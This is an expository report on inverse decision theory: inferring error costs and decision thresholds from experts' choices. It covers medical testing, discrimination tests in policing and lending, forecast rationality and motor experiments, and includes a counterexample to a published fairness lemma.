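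The comparisons also get harder towards the end. If q is spread evenly, the last thresholds compared near c = 0.1 lead to different decisions for only about 16 patients in 1,000, 14 healthy and 2 ill. Moving the threshold a distance d away from c raises the expected loss by only d²/2 per patient, which is 0.005 when d is 0.1. An expert who can't notice a difference that small can't tell a threshold of 0.1 from one of 0.2. A single patient with a q of 0.2 is easier for a doctor with c = 0.1 to judge, because the wrong decision raises the expected loss by 0.1. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that their method tolerates mistakes on close comparisons, but the possible error in the weights grows with the square root of the smallest difference the expert reliably notices.

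A large advantage of metric elicitation is that the expert doesn't have to estimate any patient's risk, because the tables already contain the error rates. A doctor who overestimates the danger of chest pain, or never reads the blood test, can still say which table is better. The method therefore avoids much of IDT's difficulty of separating beliefs from losses, although a doctor who overweights small probabilities may also overweight small error rates.

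### What the description–experience gap shows

Robertson and colleagues argue that people find it harder to compare confusion matrices than to classify examples, and they cite research on the description–experience gap. But that research is mainly about how people learn probabilities. *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) reviews experiments in which some people read the outcomes and probabilities of two gambles before choosing, while others learn about the gambles by pressing two unlabelled buttons. The first group chooses as if rare outcomes were more likely than they are, and the second chooses as if they were less likely.

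One reason is that people take few samples, typically a median of 11 to 19 per problem, and may never see the rare outcome. But the gap didn't disappear when people took 50 or 100 samples, and Hertwig and Erev report that researchers disagree about the other causes. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (Ludvig and Spetch, 2011) found a gap even for outcomes with a probability of 50 percent.

*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) gives an example that can be translated into a decision about treatment. People choose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. If treatment always carries a loss of 3 and leaving an ill patient untreated carries a loss of 32, then c = 3/32, or about 0.094, so a doctor should treat at a risk of 10 percent. Most people who read a description of the options accept the certain loss, which corresponds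 to treating, while most who learn about the options from experience take the gamble. A learner given the true risk would infer a c of at most 0.10 from the first group's choices and a c above 0.10 from the second group's.

In a meta-analysis that Hertwig and Wulff cite, the gap averaged 18.7 percentage points when one option was safe, as in this example, and 7 points when both were risky. A treatment decision can be either kind, depending on whether the main downside of treatment is certain or arises only for healthy patients.

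This is a good reason to expect the two methods to give different values of c, but it doesn't show that classifying cases gives the right one. Hertwig and Wulff call description and experience "powerful but imperfect teachers". *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* gives the example of vaccination, where parents who read about rare side effects may overestimate them and doctors who rely on their own experience may underestimate them. Classifying a written case that states the risk is also a decision from description.

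A better argument for having doctors classify cases is that they do this at work, so the resulting c is more likely to predict their decisions. Comparing tables of error rates is closer to the real task of an official choosing between two screening programmes.

People also differ in which method they prefer. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) compared three ways of building a personal filter for online comments: labelling examples, writing rules and describing preferences to a language model. Participants had to review fewer comments with the last method. Some liked having to spell out what they wanted, while another worried that fixed statements would become outdated as preferences changed.

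### Trials with people

In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tested metric elicitation on ten people aged 25 to 28. Participants compared cancer classifiers, with results shown as flow charts and bar charts with numbers out of 100. The inferred c ranged from 0.03 to 0.36, or cost ratios from 31 down to 1.8. Six of the ten had a ratio between 6 and 7.

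Each participant then made 15 more comparisons between randomly chosen classifiers. The inferred metric predicted 73 to 100 percent of each person's answers, and at least 87 percent for nine of the ten. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline, so it's unclear how good this accuracy is. Many of the random comparisons may have been easy enough for almost any sensible metric to predict. In interviews, everyone thought missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but nobody could say with full confidence how much worse, which supports the case for inferring the ratio instead of asking for it. Five participants had no knowledge of healthcare and only two reported some, so the study is weak evidence about doctors.

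In a larger study, *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, Yokota and Nakao (2025) showed 837 online workers ten job applicants at a time, with the actual hiring results and the predictions of two models. Each worker judged which model was better 20 times, and the whole survey took 18 minutes on average. From these judgments, the researchers estimated how much weight each worker gave to each of seven metrics.

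The two largest groups, with 377 and 368 people, disagreed about whether specificity (the share of unsuccessful applicants whom the model correctly rejects) matters more than precision. This is puzzling, because false positives lower both. Twenty choices are also very few for estimating seven weights, especially when the metrics overlap, so the split may come partly from estimation error rather than real differences in what people want.

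Asking people to specify metrics directly can take much longer. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants chose fairness metrics and set acceptable limits for them in individual sessions with a researcher, which averaged about 110 minutes. The sessions covered more than Yokota and Nakao's survey did, so the times aren't strictly comparable.

### More than two classes

With k possible diagnoses, the table of losses has k² entries. The k baselines and the unit of measurement don't affect the expert's choices, which leaves k² − k − 1 numbers that do. That is 1 for two diagnoses, 5 for three and 19 for five.

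Breaking a choice among many options into pairs requires independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the expert's preference between any two options doesn't depend on the others. An expert who minimises expected loss satisfies this assumption, because the expected loss of each option doesn't depend on the other options. An expert with a ratio metric may violate it, because a new option can change the best achievable score and therefore the trade-off between the old options.

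Even when independence holds, one threshold doesn't always determine the choice between two options. Suppose a patient may have a heart attack, a blood clot in the lung, or neither. The choice between treating for a heart attack and treating for a clot also depends on how much each treatment would harm someone who has neither. One threshold is enough only if the patient certainly has one of the two conditions.

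*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) extends metric elicitation to k classes. A simple version considers only how often a classifier gets each class right, so the metric has k weights, with k − 1 ratios between them. The algorithm finds each ratio with a separate search, using classifiers that predict only two of the classes. This saves many questions but assumes that all mistakes about a given condition are equally bad, so that mistaking a heart attack for a clot is as bad as sending the patient home.

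Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025), in *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, add other features of a classifier, such as its price or speed, to the metric. In simulations, their method recovered the weights to two decimal places, using 120 comparisons for two classes and two extra features, and 200 for three classes and three extra features. With a tolerance of 0.05 instead of 0.001, it would need 60 and 100, still three to five times as many as Ali and colleagues' search required.

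## Can it show that an expert holds groups to different standards?

A doctor who uses the same c for everyone may still treat two groups at very different rates, because the groups may face different risks. To find out whether the doctor also weighs errors differently for each group, Laidlaw and Russell let the loss function depend on a sensitive attribute A, such as whether a patient has insurance. In group a, the loss is c_a for a false positive and 1 − c_a for a false negative. A doctor can minimise this loss separately for each group, so the learner can split the decisions by group and estimate one threshold for each.

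Suppose the doctor treats an insured patient with a q of 0.08 and sends home an uninsured patient with a q of 0.12. Then c is at most 0.08 for insured patients and above 0.12 for uninsured ones. The doctor would accept at least 11 unnecessary treatments to avoid one missed heart attack among the insured, but fewer than 8 among the uninsured. If IDT's assumptions hold, one such pair of patients is enough to show unequal standards. Equal standards are harder to show, because the thresholds may differ by too little to detect from the data.

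The learner also needs enough decisions from each group. If q is spread evenly in both groups, 88 decisions per group are enough to put both estimates within 0.05 of the truth with 95 percent confidence. But if only one patient in ten is uninsured, the learner needs decisions on about 880 patients to get 88 for the uninsured group.

### Why success rates can mislead

Researchers often use simpler tests for unequal standards. A benchmark test compares how often each group receives a given decision, but it can't distinguish unequal standards from unequal risks. The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares how often the decision turns out to be right for each group. If treated patients in one group turn out to be ill more often than those in another, the doctor seems to have required stronger evidence before treating the first group.

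The outcome test averages over everyone above the threshold, but only people near the threshold provide evidence of where it is. This problem is called infra-marginality. Suppose the doctor treats everyone with a q of at least 0.4. In one group, all the treated patients have a q of 0.42, and in the other they all have a q of 0.90. The success rates are 42 and 90 percent, although the doctor applied the same threshold to both groups.

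The benchmark and outcome tests can both give the wrong answer. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example in which police search 71 percent of red drivers and 64 percent of blue drivers. They find contraband on 39 percent of the red drivers they search and 44 percent of the blue drivers. Both tests suggest that officers need less evidence to search red drivers. This is correct if the threshold is 30 percent for red drivers and 35 percent for blue drivers. But if the risks of blue drivers are more spread out, a blue threshold of 25 percent produces the same rates, and officers then need less evidence to search blue drivers.

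### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues developed the threshold test to estimate the thresholds themselves. It assumes that each stop works as follows:

1. The officer judges the probability that the driver has contraband. For each race and police department, these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with its own mean and spread.
2. The officer searches the driver if the probability is at least the department's threshold for that race.
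3. A search finds contraband with the probability that the officer judged.

Each combination of race and department has three unknowns (a mean, a spread and a threshold) but only two observed rates, for searches and successful searches. With 100 departments and four racial groups, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 rates. The test therefore assumes that each mean and each spread combines one effect for race with one for the department, which leaves 606 unknowns. It also uses Bayesian priors that pull the estimates for departments with few stops towards the average.

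Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina from 2009 to 2014. The last column of the table gives their thresholds as cost ratios, where a false positive is a search that finds nothing.

| Drivers | Stops that led to a search | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
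| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 5.7 |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 13.3 |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 15.7 |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 6.7 |

In Raleigh, 16 percent of searches of black drivers found contraband, compared with 13 percent of searches of white drivers, so the outcome test suggests bias against white drivers. The threshold test suggests bias against black drivers, with search thresholds of 6 percent for black drivers and 9 percent for white drivers, because it estimates that more black drivers were at high risk of carrying contraband. Some independent evidence supports that estimate. Stops of black drivers were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband.

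Simoiu and colleagues still found a gap between groups when they let thresholds vary randomly from stop to stop, and when they counted only searches that legally required probable cause, a stricter standard of evidence. But they couldn't check whether officers suspected more serious crimes when searching black and Hispanic drivers, which might justify a lower threshold.

The larger problem is that the test's results depend heavily on its assumptions about the risk distributions. In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) object that the estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone don't identify them. Goel himself helped develop the threshold test.

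IDT makes no assumption about how risk is distributed within each group, because it starts with q for every case. Laidlaw and Russell suggest that its accuracy guarantees may make it more attractive than the threshold test in many settings. But those guarantees assume that the learner already knows what the threshold test has to estimate. A hospital with detailed records and follow-up on untreated patients might know each patient's q. Police records seldom describe everything an officer saw, and they can't show what an unsearched driver was carrying.

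### Do unequal thresholds violate group calibration?

Laidlaw and Russell also relate c to a standard of fairness called group calibration, or sufficiency. By their definition, a decision rule satisfies it if there is a score r(x) and a cut-off t such that

- the expert chooses 1 exactly when r(x) is at least t, and
- among people with the same score, the share with Y = 1 is the same in every group.

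The first part of their Lemma 5.2 states that an expert with the same c for every group satisfies group calibration. The proof uses the score

r(x) = q(x) + h(x)

where h(x) is the expert's decision. An untreated patient's score is q, which is at most c. A treated patient's score is q + 1, which is at least c + 1. So the expert treats exactly the patients whose score is at least c + 1. The score also determines the risk: it is r for untreated patients and r − 1 for treated ones. Once we know a patient's score, knowing the group tells us nothing more about how likely the patient is to be ill. (Adding h to q is necessary only because the expert may treat some patients with a q of exactly c and not others.)

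The second part of the lemma states the converse, that if two groups have different values of c and some patients have a q between those values, the expert violates group calibration. The following counterexample, which is original to this report, shows that this is false.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Values of q, equally likely | 0.10, 0.42, 0.58 | 0.10, 0.50 |
| Threshold | 0.40 | 0.45 |
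| Share ill among the treated | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share ill among the untreated | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the score is the decision itself (r = h), then in each group half of the patients with a score of 1 are ill, and so are 10 percent of those with a score of 0. The rule therefore satisfies group calibration, even though the groups' thresholds differ and some patients have a q of 0.42, which lies between the two thresholds.

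The published proof has an error in its comparison of success rates. Group A's success rate is the share of its treated patients who are ill, but the proof instead uses the share among everyone in either group whose q is above group A's threshold. It makes the same mistake for group B. Raising the threshold in a single population removes the treated patients with the lowest risk and so raises the success rate. But when two populations have different risks, the one with the higher threshold needn't have the higher success rate, which is the problem of infra-marginality again.

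In this example, a threshold of 0.40 for both groups would lead to the same decisions, so a learner couldn't tell that the thresholds differ. The converse fails even when the decisions reveal the difference. Suppose the equally likely risks are 0.26, 0.42 and 0.58 in group A, and 0.10, 0.42 and 0.50 in group B. The doctor treats patients with a risk of 0.42 in group A but not in group B. Yet in both groups, half of the treated patients and 26 percent of the untreated ones are ill.

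The score q + h from the first half of the lemma works for any thresholds between 0 and 1. Treated patients always score above 1 and untreated patients below 1, and the score still determines the risk. So unequal thresholds never violate group calibration as Laidlaw and Russell define it. They would violate it if the definition required the score to be q itself, because a single cut-off on q would have to fit both groups.

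Unequal thresholds are still evidence of unequal standards. A doctor who treats patients in one group but sends home patients with the same risk in another is weighing the errors differently for the two groups, whether or not this violates group calibration.

### What the learner doesn't see

Better information about one group can make an expert appear to favour it, even if the expert holds both groups to the same standard. Suppose the records put everyone's risk at 0.15, and the doctor treats half of group A and nobody in group B. The doctor may have a c of 0.2 for everyone and be able to see which patients in group A have a risk of 0.25 and which have a risk of 0.05, but be unable to distinguish patients in group B this way. Lieli and Stinchcombe's range, which allows for private information, puts c at no more than 0.30 for group A and above 0.15 for group B. The ranges overlap, so the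 learner can't conclude that the standards differ.

An unrecorded feature may also affect the losses. Simoiu and colleagues give the example of officers who need less evidence to search any driver at night. If these officers stop more black drivers at night, the average threshold for black drivers will be lower even if officers ignore race. Simoiu and colleagues split their data by time of day, and separately by year, age and gender, and still found lower thresholds for black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers in every subset.

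But adjusting for a feature can also hide discrimination. Gaebler and Goel describe officers who search people on less evidence in neighbourhoods with many minority residents, but treat everyone within a neighbourhood alike. A comparison within neighbourhoods would show no discrimination. As in the study of New York judges, the researcher has to decide which features may legitimately affect the losses, and can't infer this from the decisions.

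Finally, unequal thresholds may come from mistaken beliefs. If a doctor with c = 0.1 underestimates women's odds of a heart attack by half, the doctor starts treating women at a true risk of 0.18. The learner would infer a c of 0.18 for women and 0.10 for men. Gaebler and Goel count this as a double standard too, because they define standards relative to the true risk, whatever the decision-maker intended. That definition suits someone who wants to know how the doctor treats women, but a double standard in this sense doesn't show that the doctor considers a missed heart attack less serious in a woman.

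### Requiring two tests to agree

Gaebler and Goel propose the robust outcome test, which needs only two rates for each group. Under this test, a bank holds a group to a higher standard if the group gets loans less often and its borrowers repay them more often. The benchmark test and the outcome test must therefore give the same result.

This works if the ratio of group 1's applicants to group 0's either always rises or always falls as the probability of repayment rises, which is called a monotone likelihood ratio condition. A preprint version, *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024), has a short proof. Suppose the bank's threshold for group 1 is no higher than its threshold for group 0.

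- If group 1 is the more creditworthy group overall, the condition implies that at least as large a share of its applicants lies above any given threshold. Group 1 therefore gets loans at least as often, and the benchmark test doesn't suggest bias against it.
- If group 1 is less creditworthy overall, its applicants above any given threshold repay no more often than group 0's. A lower threshold for group 1 can only reduce its repayment rate, so the outcome test doesn't suggest bias against it.

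One of the two tests therefore clears the bank in either case. If both suggest bias against group 1, its threshold must be higher.

The condition can fail when the risks are easier to judge in one group than in the other. In an example from the preprint, a bank lends to anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. It lends to 50 percent of one group, whose borrowers repay 62 percent of the time, and to 38 percent of the other, whose borrowers repay 67 percent of the time. The robust test wrongly indicates that the bank discriminates against the second group. It would also give the wrong result for the red and blue drivers if the blue threshold were 25 percent. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on loans, bail, police searches and law school admissions. In simulations based on those data, the test was nearly always right when it was conclusive.

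They then applied the test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 California agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination in searches of black people by 33 agencies and of Hispanic people by 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others. They couldn't check the condition in these data, because agencies recorded many details only when they searched someone.

The robust test makes weaker assumptions, but it is sometimes inconclusive. In North Carolina, the benchmark and outcome tests disagreed about black drivers in 42 of the 100 departments. The robust test would be inconclusive for those 42, whereas the threshold test gives an estimate for every department. The robust test also shows only which threshold is higher, while IDT and the threshold test estimate how far apart the thresholds are.

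Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, add assumptions instead. They compare police stops in daylight with stops in darkness, when officers have more trouble seeing a person's race. Their test assumes that each group has the same risks in both conditions and a threshold that is no higher in darkness than in daylight. In simulations, it detected more of the biased precincts than separate threshold tests for day and night, but estimated the thresholds less accurately. The simulations favoured the new test because their data satisfied its assumptions. Yuan and Ye intend the second assumption to capture the groups' thresholds moving closer together at night, but it doesn't guarantee this. For example, two groups' thresholds could be 0.5 and 0.4 by day and 0.5 and 0.2 by night, which satisfies the assumption even though the gap widens.

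*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) applies the robust outcome test to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Among 10,416 papers with borderline scores, those without an author from a top-25 institution had an acceptance rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower than other papers with the same scores. If these papers had been held to a higher standard, they should have done better afterwards than the others. Rejected papers stay public, so the researchers could check this for both rejected and accepted papers. In 27 comparisons of citations, novelty and other outcomes, they found no reliable sign of a higher standard.

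However, the gap in acceptance was 3.4 points for papers whose authors could be identified from an earlier preprint, and 0.2 points for the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the officials who make the final decision may use an author's institution as evidence of quality. An outcome test may miss this. IDT would also miss it if q took the institution into account, because the institution would change the official's estimate of q but not c. ICLR uses double-blind review to prevent officials from using that evidence, even if it is accurate.

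## What has been inferred from real decisions?

The first studies to use the name "inverse decision theory" started from the standard procedure for finding and treating precancerous changes of the cervix, and examined which losses would make it the best procedure available. They did not observe any doctor's decisions. The technique comes from Swartz's 2003 dissertation on medical decisions made in sequence, where one test result determines whether to do the next.

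### The losses that would justify a rule

An example with a single test shows the method. Suppose that 10 percent of patients have a disease. The test detects 80 percent of ill patients (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90 percent of healthy ones (its specificity). Of 1,000 patients, 170 test positive, of whom 80 are ill, and 830 test negative, of whom 20 are ill. A hospital treats everyone who tests positive and nobody else.

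The hospital could also treat nobody or treat everybody, without using the test. The total losses are

- treat if positive: 90c + 20(1 − c)
- treat nobody: 100(1 − c)
- treat everybody: 900c

The hospital's rule is at least as good as treating nobody if 90c ≤ 80(1 − c), so c can be at most 80/170, or 0.471. It is at least as good as treating everybody if 20(1 − c) ≤ 810c, so c must be at least 20/830, or 0.024. Treating only the patients who test negative is worse for every c. The rule is therefore optimal for any cost ratio from about 1.1 to 40.5. The range is wide because one yes-or-no test gives q only two possible values, 0.471 and 0.024.

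If the test itself has a cost, there are two unknowns. Let t be the loss from testing one patient, on the scale where the losses from the two errors sum to 1. The hospital's rule now has an extra loss of 1,000t, so it is optimal only if

1,000t ≤ 80 − 170c and 1,000t ≤ 830c − 20

On a graph of c and t, the pairs that satisfy both inequalities form a triangle. If the test has no burden (t = 0), c can be anywhere from 0.024 to 0.471. But if t is 0.05, c must be between 0.084 and 0.176, so the cost ratio is between 4.7 and 10.9. We can therefore infer more about c from the hospital's willingness to use a burdensome test than from its use of one with no burden. If t is above 0.063, no value of c justifies the test.

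### Cervical screening

The standard of care for cervical screening used three tests. A woman first had a Pap smear, which examines cells from the cervix. If it was positive, she had a colposcopy, in which a doctor looks at the cervix under magnification. If that was also positive, she had a biopsy, and doctors treated her if the biopsy was positive. There are many other ways to combine these tests, and comparing the standard of care with each one gives a linear inequality in the costs of the tests and the losses from wrong treatment decisions. Together, the inequalities enclose a region of losses.

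A simplified version shows how these inequalities limit the cost ratio. Let k be the cost of a biopsy, A the net loss from treating a healthy woman, and B the net loss from leaving a lesion untreated. Assume biopsies are always right.

Suppose 70 percent of women with a positive colposcopy are healthy. Treating them all without a biopsy would save k per woman but add an average loss of 0.7A, so the biopsy is worth doing only if A is at least 1.43k. Suppose also that 5 percent of women with a positive smear and a negative colposcopy have a lesion. The standard of care is to send them home, which is right only if 0.05B is at most k, so B is at most 20k. If both decisions are right, B/A is at most 14. Someone who would accept more than 14 unnecessary treatments to avoid one missed lesion should reject the standard of care.

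In *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio*, Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004) did the full calculation, using test accuracies from the medical literature and a sample of 624 women. Their costs and losses included both money and effects on patients. They found that treating women immediately after a positive colposcopy is better than the standard of care if the net loss from treating a healthy woman is less than 1.4 times the incremental cost of a biopsy.

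They then used linear programming, which finds the highest or lowest value of a quantity within such a region, to find the lowest possible cost-benefit ratio, 0.0862. In the notation used here, the cost-benefit ratio is c/(1 − c), so c is at least about 0.079 and the cost ratio is at most 11.6.

Swartz and colleagues concluded that the standard of care has a high benefit relative to its cost. The bound alone doesn't support this, because it sets a minimum for cost relative to benefit, and therefore a maximum for benefit relative to cost. They also obtained the bound by assuming that the standard of care was optimal.

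Later papers on that assumption reached different conclusions. In 2006, Swartz and colleagues compared the standard of care with an alternative that others had proposed, and found evidence supporting the standard of care. A year later, Davies and colleagues found that the standard of care was probably not optimal. They preferred a rule requiring a confirmatory biopsy for every patient with a positive Pap smear.

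Why the two papers disagree is unclear from their abstracts. Their findings may even be compatible, since the standard of care could be better than the alternative in the 2006 paper and worse than the rule in the 2007 paper. The disagreement could also come from the data. Davies and colleagues used data from both women who came for routine screening and women referred after a positive smear, and distinguished low-grade from high-grade lesions.

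In the simplified version, the choice between sending women home after a negative colposcopy and giving them a biopsy depends on whether B is more than 20k. This limit assumes that 5 percent of these women have a lesion. If 2 percent did, the limit would be 50k. Two analysts could therefore disagree about the standard of care because they estimate this risk differently or because they weigh a missed lesion against a biopsy differently.

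### Radiologists who differ in skill

A standard procedure doesn't reveal how individual doctors differ. Doctors who see similar patients often make different decisions, and different priorities are only one possible explanation. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, a study of diagnostic scans, separates variation in doctors' tendency to order a test from variation in how much patients benefit from it. But that tendency may depend on a doctor's skill as well as the doctor's loss function.

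In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) jointly estimated the skill and priorities of 3,199 radiologists. The radiologists read 4,663,840 chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration and decided whether to diagnose pneumonia. A diagnosis usually led to antibiotics.

Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also sent more patients home with undiagnosed pneumonia. If radiologists differed only in their losses, those with higher diagnosis rates would miss fewer cases, so they must have been worse at telling which patients had pneumonia.

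Lower skill can lead a radiologist to diagnose more patients even with the same c. Suppose two radiologists have c = 0.13 and see the same 20 patients, four of whom have pneumonia. One can tell exactly who is ill and diagnoses four. The other can't distinguish the patients, so each has a q of 0.20, and diagnoses all 20. A learner who looked only at diagnosis rates would wrongly conclude that the less skilled radiologist was more worried about missing pneumonia. If that radiologist also overlooks some cases in other patients, both the diagnosis rate and the miss rate will be higher than the skilled radiologist's.

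To separate skill from losses, Chan and colleagues relied on the fact that hospitals usually assign X-rays to whichever radiologist is on call, so radiologists working at the same place and time should get similar patients. The researchers counted a case as missed if a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis and then received one within ten days. They couldn't observe false positives directly, because once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether the patient had pneumonia.

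They could, however, calculate the number of false positives. Suppose 5 of every 100 patients have pneumonia, and a radiologist diagnoses it in 10 patients and misses 1 case. The radiologist must have caught 4 cases and made 6 false diagnoses.

These numbers alone put only loose limits on the radiologist's losses. Diagnosed patients have an average risk of 4/10, and undiagnosed patients 1/90. If the radiologist's beliefs are accurate, c is therefore between 0.011 and 0.4, so the radiologist could consider a missed case anywhere from 1.5 to 89 times as bad as a false positive.

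To get a single value, Chan and colleagues added a model of how radiologists read X-rays. Each patient has a hidden severity, and has pneumonia if the severity is above some level. The radiologist sees a noisy signal of the severity. Severity and signal follow a joint normal distribution, and their correlation measures the radiologist's skill. The radiologist knows this correlation and how common pneumonia is, and chooses the signal cut-off that minimises expected loss. In this model, a radiologist's diagnosis and miss rates determine both skill and the cost ratio.

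| | 10th percentile | Average | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between signal and severity | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Cost ratio | 5.60 | 6.71 | 7.91 |
| Loss parameter c | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The radiologists' cost ratios were fairly similar. Giving everyone the same skill would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 39 percent and in miss rates by 78 percent, whereas giving everyone the same cost ratio would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 29 percent and have no significant effect on the variation in miss rates. In a simulation that judged results by the average radiologist's cost ratio, requiring every radiologist to use the same cut-off made results worse, because the extra missed cases outweighed the avoided false diagnoses.

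The finding that skill varies is more secure than the estimated cost ratio of 6.71. It follows from the diagnosis and miss rates if patients are assigned almost at random. Chan and colleagues found small imbalances between radiologists' patients across all 104 local hospital units, but the finding also held in 44 units where the patients were well balanced. The cost ratio also depends on the assumption of normal distributions and on the share of patients who had pneumonia. The model estimated this share at 5.1 percent, but the data alone were consistent with anything from 1.5 to 7.3 percent. The main conclusions held when the researchers changed the sample and several assumptions.

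Chan and colleagues also interpret "preferences" broadly. A radiologist might choose a low threshold because of outside incentives or a mistaken belief about their own skill. The estimates can't distinguish these reasons from a genuine view that missing pneumonia is nearly seven times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. The radiologists also made the diagnoses jointly with the doctors who ordered the X-rays.

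### Heart attack tests that no single loss explains

Chan and colleagues assume that a less skilled radiologist knows the signal is noisy and compensates for it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer allow for doctors who don't know that their estimates of risk are wrong. They used data on emergency visits to examine whether doctors were giving heart attack tests to the right patients, and also found that doctors seem to use too few variables.

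Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied doctors' decisions to order stress tests, which check how the heart responds to exertion, and catheterization, an invasive procedure that can find a blocked artery. They trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment for a blockage. In a separate group of patients, they found that doctors tested too many people at low risk and too few at high risk.

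Among tested patients, only 1 percent of those in the lowest tenth of predicted risk went on to treatment, compared with 55 percent in the highest tenth. Tests cost about $1.35 million per year of life gained in the lowest fifth and about $46,000 in the highest fifth. Yet doctors tested only 38.3 percent of all patients whose predicted risk was in the highest fifth's range.

These decisions are hard to reconcile with any single c. If doctors had accurate beliefs and the same losses for every patient, testing a group in which 1 percent had a blockage would require a c of at most 0.01. But among the untested patients in the highest-risk range, about 8 percent died or had a serious heart problem within 30 days. Even if only half of these events came from missed blockages, leaving those patients untested would require a c above 0.04.

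The doctors might have had good reasons for not testing that the records didn't show. They did know more than the model. When the researchers added electrocardiograms to the model for patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for all the highest-risk untested patients. But this extra knowledge can't explain why so many untested patients later had serious heart problems.

Doctors might also have left some high-risk patients untested because they recognised the danger but judged the patients too frail for invasive treatment. They would still normally have ordered a heart trace for these patients, since it is cheap and harmless, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at high-risk patients who had neither a test nor a heart trace. Of these, 4.3 percent had a serious event within 30 days, more than twice the 2 percent at which common clinical rules recommend considering a test.

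Differences between shifts provide further evidence. Some triage teams sent more patients for testing than others, and which team patients met depended on when they arrived. More testing had no clear effect on patients' health on average. But high-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were about a third less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts with the least. This comparison is valid only if the shifts didn't differ in other ways that affected survival.

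Testing too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk patients suggests that doctors have mistaken beliefs. Payment for each test could explain the excess testing, because it gives doctors a reason to use a lower threshold, but a lower threshold would also lead them to test more high-risk patients. A single c fitted to these decisions wouldn't describe the doctors' priorities.

Sixty-two percent of the tests exceeded a common limit of $150,000 per year of life gained. The average would have hidden this problem, because the tests taken together cost $89,714 per year of life gained. As with police searches, we can learn little from the average about cases near the threshold.

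### Forecasts that are too high or too low

Economists infer losses from forecasts as well as from yes-or-no decisions. In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005) start from a family of loss functions and find the one that would make a series of forecasts rational. They don't need to know how the forecaster produced them.

In the simplest family, the loss is 1 − α for each unit a forecast is too high and α for each unit it is too low. The best forecast is then the value that the outcome falls below with probability α. A rational forecaster should therefore forecast too high with frequency α, so the learner can estimate α by counting how often the forecasts are too high.

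Suppose a finance ministry overestimates the budget deficit in 30 of 100 forecasts. Then α is 0.3, and the ministry considers overestimating the deficit 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as underestimating it by the same amount. The learner needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, whereas basic IDT requires q for each case.

One test of a forecaster's rationality is whether its rate of overestimation depends on what it knew. A rational ministry with a fixed α should overestimate the deficit 30 percent of the time, whatever it knew when forecasting. If it did so 50 percent of the time after an overestimate and 10 percent of the time after an underestimate, no single α would fit. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann apply this kind of test to oil price forecasts, using the previous forecast error and the previous oil price as the information forecasters had.

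Elliott and colleagues applied their method to forecasts of budget deficits in the G7 countries by the International Monetary Fund and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Allowing for unequal losses considerably changed whether the forecasts seemed rational. A follow-up, *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005), shows that older tests of rationality can be misleading if the losses are even slightly unequal, because those tests are poor at distinguishing an irrational forecaster from one who minds one kind of error more than another.

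The newer test has a similar limit, because it can detect only biases that vary with the available information. If officials are always too optimistic by the same amount, their forecasts can look just like those of a rational ministry that especially dislikes overestimating the deficit.

### Movements in the laboratory

In movement experiments, the researcher can control the task and its random errors. *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* distinguishes a loss that depends on the size of an error from one that depends on the probability of success. People with these different losses may aim at different places.

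Suppose a device shifts each of a person's movements to the right by 0 cm with probability 0.4, by 1 cm with probability 0.3, and by 6 cm with probability 0.3. The person knows this and has to choose where to aim.

| What the person minimises | Where the person aims |
|---|---|
| Average squared error | 2.1 cm to the left of the target |
| Average size of the error | 1 cm to the left |
| Number of misses, with a very small target | Straight at the target |

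Squared error penalizes the occasional large miss heavily, so the person shifts their aim to make those misses smaller. If only hits count, a large miss is no worse than a small one. The researcher can therefore infer something about the loss from where people aim, if the errors are lopsided. If the errors were symmetrical around zero and small ones were the most common, all three losses would lead people to aim straight at the target.

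Researchers have often assumed squared error because it makes the calculations easy. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* cites Körding and Wolpert's 2004 work as evidence that squared error isn't enough to describe human movement. People may also be trying to limit something the experimenter never mentioned, such as effort. Someone who throws a ball 9 metres at a target 10 metres away may be saving effort, or may expect the target to be closer than it looks.

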